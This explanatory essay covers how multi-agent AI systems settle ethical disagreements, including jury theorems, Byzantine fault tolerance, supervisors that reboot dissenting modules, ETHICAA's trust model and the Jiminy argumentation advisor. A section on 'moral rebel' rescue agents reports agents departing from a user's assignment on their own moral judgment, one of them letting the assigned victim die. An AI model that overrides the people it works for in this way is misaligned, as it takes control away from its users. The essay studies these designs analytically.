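The usual argument for voting is that a majority is right more often than its individual members. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published the first jury theorem in 1785. In the modern version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

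If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, rising to 83.7 per cent with five agents. If the agents are identical copies that always answer alike, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy. Language models come close to this limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that a majority of three samples from the same model did hardly better than a single sample.

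Independence is hard to achieve even with different agents. A, B and C read the same log, so if a clerk filed the consent form under the wrong name, all three may make the same mistake. Secret ballots would not help, because the error comes from a shared cause, not from one vote influencing another. Mutual monitoring adds more shared causes, because when the agents examine each other's reasoning, each may judge better, but they come to rely on the same material.

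Competence can also fail. If a misleading file leaves each agent with only a 30 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 21.6 per cent of the time. The encyclopedia entry includes a more realistic theorem that allows for such cases. The majority still becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way.

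The figure of 78.4 per cent is also an average over unanimous and split votes. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) examines a formula by Condorcet in which the reliability of a particular verdict depends only on the voters' competence and the winning margin. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote of three to nothing among these agents is right about 93 per cent of the time. A vote of two to one is right only 70 per cent of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. The majority is therefore more reliable than a single agent only when the vote is unanimous, but the vote was held because of a disagreement.

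Voting on the reasons detects more wrongs than voting on the verdict, but it also condemns more acts that were not wrong. Suppose that each agent is right about each of *p* and *q* 70 per cent of the time, and that all these judgements are independent. If withholding was wrong, a vote on the reasons detects this 61.5 per cent of the time (0.784 squared), but a vote on the verdict does so only 48.5 per cent of the time, because an agent has to get both claims right to reach the correct verdict. If only one of the two claims is true, so that withholding was not wrong, the vote on the verdict is correct 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.1 per cent for the vote on the reasons. In a related result, Li and Hai prove that a committee should require more votes as accepting a bad proposal becomes more harmful relative to rejecting a good one. In an ethical dispute, the agents may also disagree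 about the relative harm of these errors.

All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer. The encyclopedia entry notes that it is controversial whether moral questions have one, but the theorem does not require moral facts independent of human beings. A standard constructed by a society would do, as long as it exists before the vote and does not depend on it. A more practical problem in the care home is finding out how often A is right about wrongful refusals. That would take a set of cases with known answers, and the agents' designers may disagree about those answers as much as the agents do. Without such a set, nobody can say whether A's competence is 70 per cent, in which case a majority vote helps, or 30 per cent, in which case it does harm.

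### Byzantine agreement

Voting also requires the agents to agree on how each one voted. A faulty agent can prevent this by sending different votes to different agents. Suppose A votes "wrong" and B votes "not wrong", while C reports a vote of "wrong" to A and "not wrong" to B. A counts two votes for "wrong", B counts two for "not wrong", and each concludes that it is in the majority. If A then reports to B that C voted "wrong", B cannot tell whether C sent conflicting votes or A is misreporting C's vote.

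Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) solved this problem for computers in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They modeled the computers as generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger, some of whom may be traitors. When one general sends an order, all the loyal generals who receive it must act on the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, whose contents the sender can alter at will, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. A network therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so three agents cannot tolerate even one.

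Four agents can agree on C's vote even if one of the four is faulty. After C announces its vote, A, B and a fourth agent, D, tell each other what they heard from C, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If C lied and the others are sound, A, B and D all hold the same three reports and reach the same result. If C is sound and D is faulty, A has C's true vote both directly and through B, which outweighs D's false report. With unforgeable signatures, A and B can prove that C lied by showing each other the two contradictory ballots it signed. Signed messages make agreement possible for any number of agents, however many are faulty.

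These guarantees depend on the definition of "faulty". In the paper, a loyal general correctly executes its algorithm, while a traitor may do anything. Lamport and colleagues point out that voting makes real computers more reliable only if all working processors produce the same output from the same input. That assumption is reasonable for processors that calculate a missile's path, but it fails for ethical agents with different norms, which by design can judge the same act differently.

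Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They acknowledge that this requires a definition of a bad plan, and add, "we do not attempt to do so". They reason that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That may be true of two routes to the same hill, but an even split among sound agents over the daughter's request does not show that both answers are acceptable.

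A, B and C in the table are all loyal in this sense, since each reasons correctly and reports honestly. A perfect protocol would ensure that all three hold the same copy of the table, but its bottom row would still be contradictory. The protocol could classify an incorrect moral verdict as a fault only if a designer specified the correct verdict in advance, which would make the vote unnecessary.

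### Aumann's theorem

Another theorem seems to make voting unnecessary, because it implies that rational agents who share their opinions honestly will end up agreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before either receives any private information. Each then learns something different and calculates a posterior, an updated probability, for some event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

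Two people's numbers are common knowledge when each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In one of Aumann's examples, two people know each other's posterior probabilities but still hold different ones, 1/2 and 1/3, because one of them is not sure that the other knows both numbers.

In Aumann's main illustration, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise to 1/2. If each had made an unknown number of tosses, they might need several rounds, but their numbers would eventually match.

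The proof starts with the set of possible situations that the two people commonly know to include the real one. The first person's information divides this set into parts. Her posterior must be the same in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so it is also the event's probability in the whole set. The same argument applies to the second person's posterior. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability in that set, so their posteriors are equal.

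This would help with part of the care-home dispute. Whether disclosure would have harmed the mother is largely a factual matter, so if A and B have a common prior and trust each other's reports, they should come to agree on the probability of harm. They may still disagree about *q*. Suppose both conclude that disclosure had a 95 per cent chance of being harmless. A may accept *q* on that basis, while B requires 99 per cent before exposing a resident to the risk. Exchanging probabilities would not resolve this disagreement, because how much risk is acceptable is a question of value.

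Aumann's agreement theorem is about the probability of an event, and an agent's ranking of privacy above a family's need to know is not a probability. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that "privacy matters more here" is a claim to which an agent can assign a probability, say 80 per cent. The theorem would then apply, but only to agents that started with the same probabilities for moral claims, and agents whose designers gave them different norms did not. Aumann remarks that exchanging opinions makes sense as a way of sharing information, but not when people have "innate" differences in their priors.

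Whether people share a common prior is debatable, but a designer can give software agents one that includes moral claims. That would end many disputes. It would also create the problem Kennedy identified, because agents with the same model have fewer grounds for questioning each other.

Trust is the other weak point. Aumann notes that if two people trust each other, telling each other their posteriors makes those posteriors common knowledge. In a mutually reflective network, however, A is supposed to check whether B's dissent is a sign of damage. As long as A treats damage as a serious possibility, it cannot rely on the probability B reports, and the process that leads to agreement cannot start.

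### When the outvoted agent counts as broken

Some proposals use the vote to identify faults as well as to make decisions. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, recommend running several different AI modules in parallel and acting on what a sufficient majority agrees on. They model this on the Space Shuttle's flight computers, which could vote to exclude a computer that disagreed with the rest. They suggest that a supervisor likewise flag, reboot or replace a module that deviates from the consensus too often. They extend this to ethics, with a group of AI assistants that check each other's answers and treat a departure from the group as a fault.

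In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and drives on. They stipulate that the fifth module is mistaken, but the voting program has only the votes to go on, so the same votes would make the car drive on even if the object were a person. They acknowledge that a strict majority can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and that modules with a shared flaw in their objectives could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

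A fault detector would flag a different agent depending on which column of the table it monitors. If it monitors the votes on *p*, it flags C. If it monitors the votes on *q*, it flags B. If it monitors only the verdicts, it flags A, the one agent whose verdict follows from the reasons that the majority accepts. All three agents are working properly, but the supervisor restarts whichever one the detector flags.

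Even under Condorcet's favourable assumptions, with three independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the lone dissenter is right in three out of ten split votes. The risk of overruling a correct agent is greater when the majority shares a moral blind spot. If two agents give no weight to a resident's wish to keep a diagnosis private and the third does, the third will lose every vote in which that wish matters. It will disagree consistently on such cases, while a component with a random fault disagrees only occasionally and on all kinds of cases. A rule that restarts modules for frequent deviation will therefore restart this agent sooner than many modules that are really malfunctioning.

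If the supervisor replaces the dissenting agent with a copy of one of the others, the votes become unanimous. A unanimous vote of three would count as stronger evidence than a split one under Condorcet's formula, even though the network now has fewer independent judgements.

A network can act on the majority's verdict and still leave the outvoted agent running. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that designers could require unanimity for the most sensitive actions and pass high-risk decisions to a human reviewer when there is time. The supervisor could also restart an agent only on evidence that does not depend on which verdict was correct, such as two contradictory ballots from the same agent, or a verdict that violates the agent's own norms. This rule would protect a correct minority, but also an agent whose norms an attacker had rewritten, as long as the agent followed its new norms consistently.

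## How ETHICAA's agents judge each other

ETHICAA's agents judge each other's acts, each by its own ethics, and use the results to decide which agents to work with. The project left conflicting verdicts unresolved, whereas a majority vote would have overruled the minority. The French National Research Agency funded the project from 2013. ETHICAA's 2018 white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes*, lists partners including the aerospace research centre ONERA, computer science laboratories in Paris and Caen, and a business-school team that studies the social effects of digital technology.

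### Managing conflicts that may have no solution

The project started from the premise that an ethical conflict may have no right solution, so a system has to manage it instead. In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) describe conflicts within an agent whose rules are inconsistent, between an agent and a human operator or user, and between several agents. A longer list in the same paper adds conflicts between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, for instance over individual versus common welfare.

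In one case study, a failing drone must crash on either an outpost where its operator has relatives or a small village. The operator may have personal reasons for a choice, which the drone has no information about. In another, a scheduling assistant negotiates a meeting for a user who wants to hide part of the schedule from one participant. Belloni and colleagues suggest that agents in conflict could delay the decision, hand it to another agent, give up some goals or look for new data. One agent could also take authority from the others. But a falling drone cannot wait long, and the paper does not settle whether the drone may ever overrule its operator.

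The project's testing plans followed from the same premise. In 2014, Belloni and colleagues proposed measuring what share of known conflicts a system detected, how far it strayed from its goal afterwards, which principles it broke, and how human experts rated its explanations. They did not propose measuring whether the system had resolved a conflict correctly.

### From a situation to a rightful act

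The project's best-known model of judgement comes from Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. They separate a theory of the good, which sorts acts into moral and immoral, from a theory of the right, which picks out an acceptable act once needs and circumstances come in. A person may hold that stealing is immoral and still accept that a starving orphan takes an apple. The agent reaches its decision in four steps:

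1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which acts would satisfy a desire and which acts are possible.
3. *Goodness.* It applies its values and moral rules. A value comes with conditions, so that giving supports generosity if the recipient is poor. A moral rule then rates an act or a value in a given situation, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".
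4. *Rightness.* It applies its ethical principles. Each principle accepts or rejects an act, depending on whether the act is possible, desired and moral. The agent ranks its principles and uses the ranking to choose.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes the last step as a series of filters. The agent discards the acts that its favourite principle rules out, applies the next principle to what remains, and continues until one act is left.

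Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case that the writer Benjamin Constant raised against Kant's ethics. A fugitive hides in a house, and a killer asks the host where the fugitive is and threatens to kill the host for not cooperating. The host has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with the killer. The host has three principles, ranked here from left to right. The doctrine of double effect allows an act with a bad side effect if the act is not bad in itself, the agent neither intends the bad effect nor uses it as a means, and the reason for acting is serious enough.

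| | Double effect | Do nothing that a moral rule forbids | Act on a moral rule or a desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Lie | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Refuse to answer | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Double effect rules out lying, the next principle rules out telling the truth, and the host refuses to answer. All three principles allow refusal, so any other ranking would have led to the same act. The first column is disputable, because telling the truth may get the fugitive killed. A programmer has to write each principle as a function, and another might have written double effect to rule out telling the truth as well. ETHICAA's white paper warns that "values" coded in a machine are simplified representations of complex concepts and do not make the machine moral.

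### Robin Hood's verdicts on Little John

Cointe and colleagues programmed a small world of Robin Hood characters to show how one agent judges another. The characters can give to, steal from, tax or court one another, or wait. Robin Hood wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he has a moral rule that favours generosity to the poor. He believes that Peter is rich and that Paul is the only poor character.

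Robin Hood's favourite principle accepts only acts that are possible, moral and desired. No act qualifies, because he has no desire to give to Paul. His second principle accepts possible and moral acts that he does not actively want to avoid. Giving to Paul is the only such act, so he does it. His third principle accepts possible and desired acts that are not immoral, such as courting Marian or stealing from Peter. If he had ranked the third principle above the second, he would have chosen one of those acts instead, even with the same beliefs, desires and moral rules.

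Little John then gives to Peter. In a *blind* judgement, Robin Hood has no information about Little John except this act, and compares it with the act that Robin Hood's own process selects, which is giving to Paul. The two acts differ, so Robin Hood judges Little John "unethical".

In a *partially informed* judgement, the program replaces part of Robin Hood's knowledge with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood uses these beliefs but keeps his own ethics, his verdict becomes "ethical". A judge can also borrow only the other agent's moral rules, as a layperson does when assessing a physician against the medical code, or only the other agent's principles and their ranking. In a *fully informed* judgement, the program replaces all of that knowledge, so Robin Hood can reproduce Little John's whole reasoning and compare the two results.

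The blind test is severe because it counts as unethical any act that the judge would not have chosen, however harmless. Robin Hood would therefore also have called Little John unethical for waiting. *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a later ETHICAA report by Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), has a similar example. Courting Marian breaks none of Robin Hood's moral rules, but it is unethical whenever he could give money to a poor peasant instead, and ethical when he can't. Agents that call everything short of the best available act "unethical" will often find fault with each other.

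Replacing one agent's beliefs, moral rules or principles with the other's, one component at a time, could help two agents find the source of a disagreement. In the care home, agent B judges that the front desk was wrong to withhold the medical record. If B adopts A's belief that the mother refused consent and then approves of withholding the record, the two agents disagreed about a fact. If B still disapproves, and changes its verdict only after adopting A's moral rules or principles, they disagreed about ethics.

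The substitution does not settle even the factual disputes, though. Robin Hood finds out why Little John gave to Peter, but not whether Peter is poor. And a fully informed judgement tests only whether Little John did what his own ethics require, so an agent whose ethics recommend robbing the poor could also pass.

The judge also needs access to the other agent's beliefs and ethics. Cointe and colleagues mention communication and inference as possible ways to get this information but treat the question as outside the scope of their paper, and they assume that all agents share one vocabulary of values. If Robin Hood has to rely on Little John's own reports, Little John can excuse the act by lying about his beliefs. Kennedy's monitors did not have this problem, because they read each other's traces directly.

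### Traders with environmental values

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier applied the process to a simulated stock market. For each asset, ten agents traded at random to create activity. Eight speculators without ethics and two ethical agents looked for opportunities. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. The speculators bought a share when its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its average over the last 40, and otherwise sold it. They reversed this rule when the price moved unusually far from the average. The ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades they desired, then judged those trades by their own environmental values.

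One of the companies was EDF, a French energy producer that the agents believed ran on nuclear power. By their values, trading EDF shares was immoral because it conflicted with promoting renewable energy, but moral because it supported the fight against climate change. Each agent's three principles settled this internal conflict without comparing the two values, because all three rejected any act that was immoral in some respect. The agent therefore never bought or sold EDF shares, although an investor that objects to nuclear power would be expected to sell them.

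Trading shares in Legrand, which makes electrical equipment and has an environmental label, was moral without qualification, and the ethical agents traded these shares most. The agents traded other shares when no moral trade was possible. Cointe and colleagues could not yet say how much these ethics would cost an investor with a realistic trading strategy.

An agent with the same beliefs and values would have been willing to trade EDF if its principle accepted any act with at least one moral reason in its favour. Two investors who agree on every fact and value could thus reach opposite verdicts on the same trade, because their principles treat acts with both good and bad sides differently.

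### From verdicts to trust

The ethical traders in this experiment judged only their own trades. In the 2018 report, Boissier and colleagues had them judge everyone else's as well. Whenever a trade goes through, the agents receive a message and judge the trade by their own ethics. Each agent's verdicts on another add up to an *image* of that agent, a number between 0 and 1:

image = (total weight of the acts that conform to the judge's ethics) ÷ (total weight of all the acts judged)

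In the simulation, every act had the same weight. An image below 0.4 counted as "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 as "neutral", and anything higher as "congruent". When the image passes a threshold set for the judge, the judge begins to trust the other agent, and it can require this trust before delegating a task or sharing information. A judge can also keep a separate image for each set of moral rules, so it can trust an agent on the environment but not on honesty.

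The weights could express a moral attitude, such as forgiveness. Suppose an agent's first five trades violate the judge's ethics and its next five conform. With equal weights, the image is 0.5, which is neutral. A forgiving judge that counts the recent trades double gets 10/15, or about 0.67, which is congruent. Two judges with the same ethics and the same observations can therefore disagree about whom to trust. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, point out that trusting is itself an act, so an agent can have moral rules about it and judge whether it was right to trust another agent. They also planned to give the agents a form of shame.

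The simulation had three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, as well as the agents that traded at random. As Boissier and colleagues expected, a judge's images of the agents that shared its ethics stayed close together. Its images of most others slowly settled at values that depended on how those agents behaved. Boissier and colleagues report how these images developed, but not whether agents that relied on them chose better partners.

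Some of the random traders had images of exactly 0 or exactly 1 throughout. Each of them dealt in an assigned asset, and if the judge considered every trade in that asset moral, the trader received a perfect score despite having no ethics. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model compares behaviour with an ethics and does not consider intentions. The image also does not show why the judge considered an agent's acts unethical. The cause may be different moral rules, different principles or a different reading of the situation.

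*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) summarises a psychological model of blame in which people first detect that someone has broken a norm and caused the harm, then ask whether it was intentional, and then consider the reasons. Self-defence, for example, reduces the blame. The market judge stops after the first step, so its trust measures how similar another agent's behaviour is to its own. That may be enough for choosing a business partner, but it is weak evidence that the partner will behave well in a new situation.

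### When trust divides the network

ETHICAA's verdicts are always relative to the beliefs and ethics that the judge used. Little John can judge an action ethical while Robin Hood judges it unethical, and both verdicts can be true without either agent having to treat the other as broken. This is an advantage over systems that restart a module for dissenting too often, because an agent in the minority can keep its ethics and continue to criticise the others. The disadvantage is that no verdict is binding on an agent with different ethics. Robin Hood can record the disagreement and stop cooperating with Little John, but the model has no way to determine which of them is right.

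Withdrawing cooperation works in a market, where an agent that refuses one partner can usually find another, but it does not help the care home decide what to do with the record. If A and B stop trusting each other, the daughter is still waiting at the front desk, and whichever agent controls access to the record decides what happens to it.

Repeated distrust can also split a network. Suppose three agents have one ethic, three have another, and the two ethics give the same verdict on 30 per cent of everyday acts. If every agent follows its own ethic, its image will be close to 1 in its own group and about 0.3 in the other, and an image of 0.3 counts as improper. Each agent then trusts only the two others that share its ethic, although none has malfunctioned. If the two ethics agreed on 95 per cent of acts, all six agents would trust each other, even if the remaining 5 per cent were matters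 of life and death. The model permits giving more weight to acts with serious consequences, which would reveal such a disagreement, but the agents would first have to judge what is serious.

Boissier and colleagues foresaw such groups. In an example they did not implement, Robin Hood and Little John notice that their ethics are similar and form the Merry Men, while the Sheriff of Nottingham gathers Soldiers who agree that all theft is immoral. Friar Tuck also believes that all theft is immoral, but joins the Merry Men, who object only to stealing from the poor. The Sheriff may now think worse of Friar Tuck without having seen him do anything new. Boissier and colleagues ask whether Friar Tuck should make an exception to his rule, and whether the Merry Men should revise theirs, but leave both questions open. They expect organisations could merge when their ethics are similar and split when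 they become inconsistent.

A network that divides in this way loses much of the benefit of mutual monitoring, because each group has stopped trusting the outsiders who are most likely to notice its moral blind spots. Boissier and colleagues mention tolerance as a value that could guide how an agent forms its images of others. A tolerant agent would apply a low moral threshold until it had observed enough of another agent's acts. That might delay a split, but it would not prevent one if the agents' ethics really differ.

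The agents also do not learn from their disagreements. Chaput and colleagues object that explicit but fixed knowledge cannot adapt when a society's ethics change. *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021) describes a related design in which judging agents assess learning agents that distribute energy in a simulated electricity grid. Several judges with different points of view can assess the same learner and so give it richer feedback. The learners came to comply with the judges' rules, even when the rules changed. However, the learners do not judge the judges, so the agents are not equals, as they would be if they all judged each other.

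### Five rescuers in one world

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) shows experimentally how differently agents can behave when only their ethics differ. Its five rescue agents have the same planning abilities. A user assigns each agent one victim to save, and a "moral rebel" is an agent that may depart from its assignment for moral reasons. The amoral agent just carries out the assignment. The utilitarian agent also picks up other victims when that raises its utility score. The deontic agent keeps to its assignment but follows a norm against entering hazard zones. The utilitarian-deontic agent makes the extra rescues and follows the norm. The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim.

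In their illustration, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, and the agent could also rescue Sheila or Max. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then ran all five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. The agent could carry two victims at a time and had to reach each victim within 45 time units. The percentages below are from runs in which crossing a hazard zone broke the norm but took no extra time.

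| Agent | What it does in the illustration | Assigned victim saved in the 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | heads for John through the hazards | 100% |
| Utilitarian | turns off through the hazards to save Sheila, too late for John | 63.3% |
| Deontic | goes around the hazards to John | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | goes around the hazards to Sheila, too late for John | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | goes around the hazards to John, then saves Max | 81.1% |

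When each step into a hazard zone took six time units instead of one, the amoral agent's rate fell to 72.6 per cent, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81 per cent. Obeying the norm helped with the assignment in this case, because taking the longer route around a hazard zone was often faster than crossing it.

Each agent ran alone, so they never judged each other, but ETHICAA's process suggests how they would. A dutiful agent that saw the utilitarian-deontic agent abandon John for Sheila would judge this unethical. It would reach the same verdict using the other agent's beliefs, because both have the same map and deadlines. The utilitarian-deontic agent could also condemn the dutiful agent for driving past Sheila.

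The results nevertheless give the dutiful agent an argument that the utilitarian-deontic agent could accept without changing its values. In the runs without the time penalty, the dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims on average and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.36, and neither ever entered a hazard zone. An agent that aims to save as many people as possible within the norm should therefore prefer the dutiful policy. The utilitarian-deontic agent does worse partly because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It scores a detour by the situation just after it has picked up the extra victim, adding 50 points for each victim on board and subtracting 100 for each death. If John would die only later in the trip, his death is not counted.

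No such argument is available between the dutiful agent and the amoral one. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim by driving through zones that the dutiful agent refuses to enter, while the dutiful agent lost almost one in five. The experiment measures how many assigned victims the dutiful agent loses by following the norm, but the two agents would still disagree about whether the norm is worth those losses.

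## The Jiminy advisor and settlement by argument

ETHICAA's agents can leave a disagreement unresolved, but a machine that has to act needs a decision. For example, a smart speaker that records evidence of a planned attack will either report it or stay silent, even if its owner, its maker and the law require different things. The Jiminy advisor is a design for settling such disagreements by argument. It is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposed the architecture, and *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) worked out its logic in full. The University of Luxembourg lists the 2023 system as the forerunner of a "Dialogue Jiminy".

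### A council of avatars

The stakeholders in a machine's conduct include its users, its maker and the lawmakers where it operates. Liao and colleagues argue that letting any one of them alone define right conduct would harm the others' interests. Stakeholders cannot be available every time the machine faces a moral choice, so each supplies norms in advance, and a software stand-in called an *avatar* argues from those norms. Together the avatars form the machine's "moral council".

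In the 2019 paper's example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. The home can take no action, alert only the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The law's avatar recommends calling the police. The parents' avatar recommends leaving the matter to the parents, and the manufacturer's avatar recommends protecting its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.

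According to Liao and colleagues, a yes or no from each avatar would not be enough, because the stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or, as they add in the 2023 paper, none at all. In the example, the teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour, but the home's observations show that the purpose was recreational. If the teenager had only voted against calling the police, nobody could have discovered that the objection rested on a false assumption.

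They also reject majority rule and any rule that always puts the law above the manufacturer or regulators above users. They state this as a design goal without arguing for it at length, but their third requirement supports it. Stakeholders may not know each other's norms, so the machine has to explain its choices to them, and a vote count is a poor explanation. A majority's decision can also contradict its own reasons, as the vote among three agents showed. The result would also depend on how finely the designers divide the stakeholders, since separate avatars for the parents and the teenager would give one household two votes.

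### Which arguments stand

Jiminy uses abstract argumentation, a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. An admissible set is a *preferred extension* if no larger admissible set contains it.

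Suppose the care home has three arguments about the daughter's request:

- *Inform*: show her the record, because families should know how their relatives are doing.
- *Refusal*: do not show it, because the mother refused consent.
- *Withdrawal*: the mother withdrew her refusal yesterday.

*Refusal* attacks *Inform*, and *Withdrawal* attacks *Refusal*. Nothing attacks *Withdrawal*, so it is accepted. *Refusal* is rejected because nothing defends it against *Withdrawal*, and *Inform* is accepted because its only attacker is rejected. The single preferred extension is {*Inform*, *Withdrawal*}, and it would be the same if ten avatars had put forward *Refusal*.

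If we remove *Withdrawal* and let the other two arguments attack each other, there are two preferred extensions, {*Inform*} and {*Refusal*}, because each argument can answer the other's attack. The theory gives no basis for choosing between them. A more cautious standard, the *grounded extension*, includes only arguments that nothing attacks, plus whatever those arguments defend. Here it is empty. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions in their main example because the cautious standard often gives no recommendation.

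When three arguments form a ring, each attacking the next, even the preferred extension is empty, because no argument attacks its own attacker and any two of them conflict. Whether such cycles arise depends partly on which agents may argue with each other. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that applies Dung's method to language-model agents negotiating software requirements. When the agents argued in pairs, the graphs had no cycles and the two standards gave the same result. Arbitration across the pairs introduced cycles, and the two standards then gave different results.

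### From norms to obligations

Jiminy builds its arguments from three kinds of norm. A *constitutive* norm classifies something, as in "weekly visits count as sharing in a resident's care". A *regulative* norm creates an obligation, such as keeping records confidential. A *permissive* norm makes an exception, such as allowing relatives who share in the care to see the record.

The program starts from what the machine has observed, the *brute facts*. It applies the constitutive norms repeatedly until they yield nothing new, and the results are *institutional facts*. For example, it derives from the daughter's weekly visits that she shares in the care. It then applies the regulative and permissive norms once to obtain obligations and permissions. It never infers a fact from an obligation, such as that a form is on file because a clerk has a duty to file it. Liao and colleagues compare such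 inferences to wishful thinking.

Each such derivation is an argument, and some kinds of argument outrank others. Brute facts outrank institutional facts, and both outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, because they state exceptions. The permission to show the daughter the record therefore defeats the obligation to keep it confidential.

Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In a *normative conflict*, the norms support incompatible institutional facts, for example that weekly visits count as sharing in the care and that they do not. In a *moral dilemma*, the surviving arguments include two obligations that cannot both be met. A normative conflict can cause a moral dilemma, but contrary norms do not always do so, because an exception may cancel one of them. Because all the avatars advise one machine, an ethical conflict between two avatars is a moral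 dilemma for the machine.

### Four stages

Jiminy checks for moral dilemmas in four stages:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately and compares the obligations that survive.
2. It pools the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It pools the norms, so that an argument can begin with one stakeholder's classification and end with another's obligation or permission.
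4. It applies norms of its own, which rank the stakeholders according to the context. One such norm might put the law above everyone else when a life is in danger.

If a stage contains no dilemma, Jiminy can recommend that stage's surviving obligations. For sensitive applications, designers can make Jiminy stop at the first such stage, so that it ranks stakeholders only when nothing else works. For a self-driving car, Jiminy can work through the stages until time runs out. Liao and colleagues generally expect later stages to give better recommendations, but the number of candidate sets grows exponentially.

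### The smart speaker

Their main example is a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway. The speaker collects data about its users, and the data reveal a danger in which many people could die. Three stakeholders supply two norms each:

| Stakeholder | If... | then... |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the company made the speaker | the speaker must obey the law |
| Law | the company does business in Norway | it must follow the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation |
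| User | the speaker collects data | it must protect privacy |
| User | the speaker finds a threat | it must report the threat |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | it must collect data without asking permission |
| Manufacturer | the company is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business there |

The paper stipulates which obligations exclude each other. Protecting privacy and obeying the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. The other two attacks go only one way. Protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission attacks obeying the law.

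In the first stage, the law's avatar recommends that the speaker obey the law, and the manufacturer's avatar recommends that it collect data. The user's two norms, privacy and reporting, conflict, and privacy prevails because the argument for reporting cannot attack it back. At the end of this stage, all three stakeholders disagree.

Pooling the arguments leaves two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat, while in the other it protects privacy. Neither includes obeying the law, because that argument does not counter the attack from the argument for data collection.

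The third stage produces a new argument. The manufacturer's norm classifies the company as doing business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to follow the GDPR. This obligation and data collection attack each other, which adds support for obeying the law. But there are now three preferred extensions instead of two: obey the law, follow the GDPR and report; collect data and report; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the norms has made matters worse here, but show that it can also help. If the law permitted companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy, and did not mention the GDPR, the third stage would leave only one option, to obey the law and report the threat.

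In the original example, Jiminy has to use its own norms. When a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. The law also outranks the user if the device has found a threat; otherwise, the user outranks the law. Under these norms, the argument for obeying the law defeats the arguments for privacy and data collection. Once the privacy argument is defeated, no argument attacks the one for reporting the threat. Jiminy therefore recommends obeying the law, following the GDPR and reporting the threat.

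The outcome depends on the threat, since without it the same norms would have led the speaker to protect privacy and follow the GDPR. Liao and colleagues treat the threat as a brute fact that nobody can dispute. They note that in practice it could be an institutional fact, open to debate, and that they simplified it for brevity. Oddly, obeying the law also excludes protecting privacy in the example, even though one of the laws is a data-protection regulation. This affects the result because the speaker reports the threat only after the law has defeated privacy.

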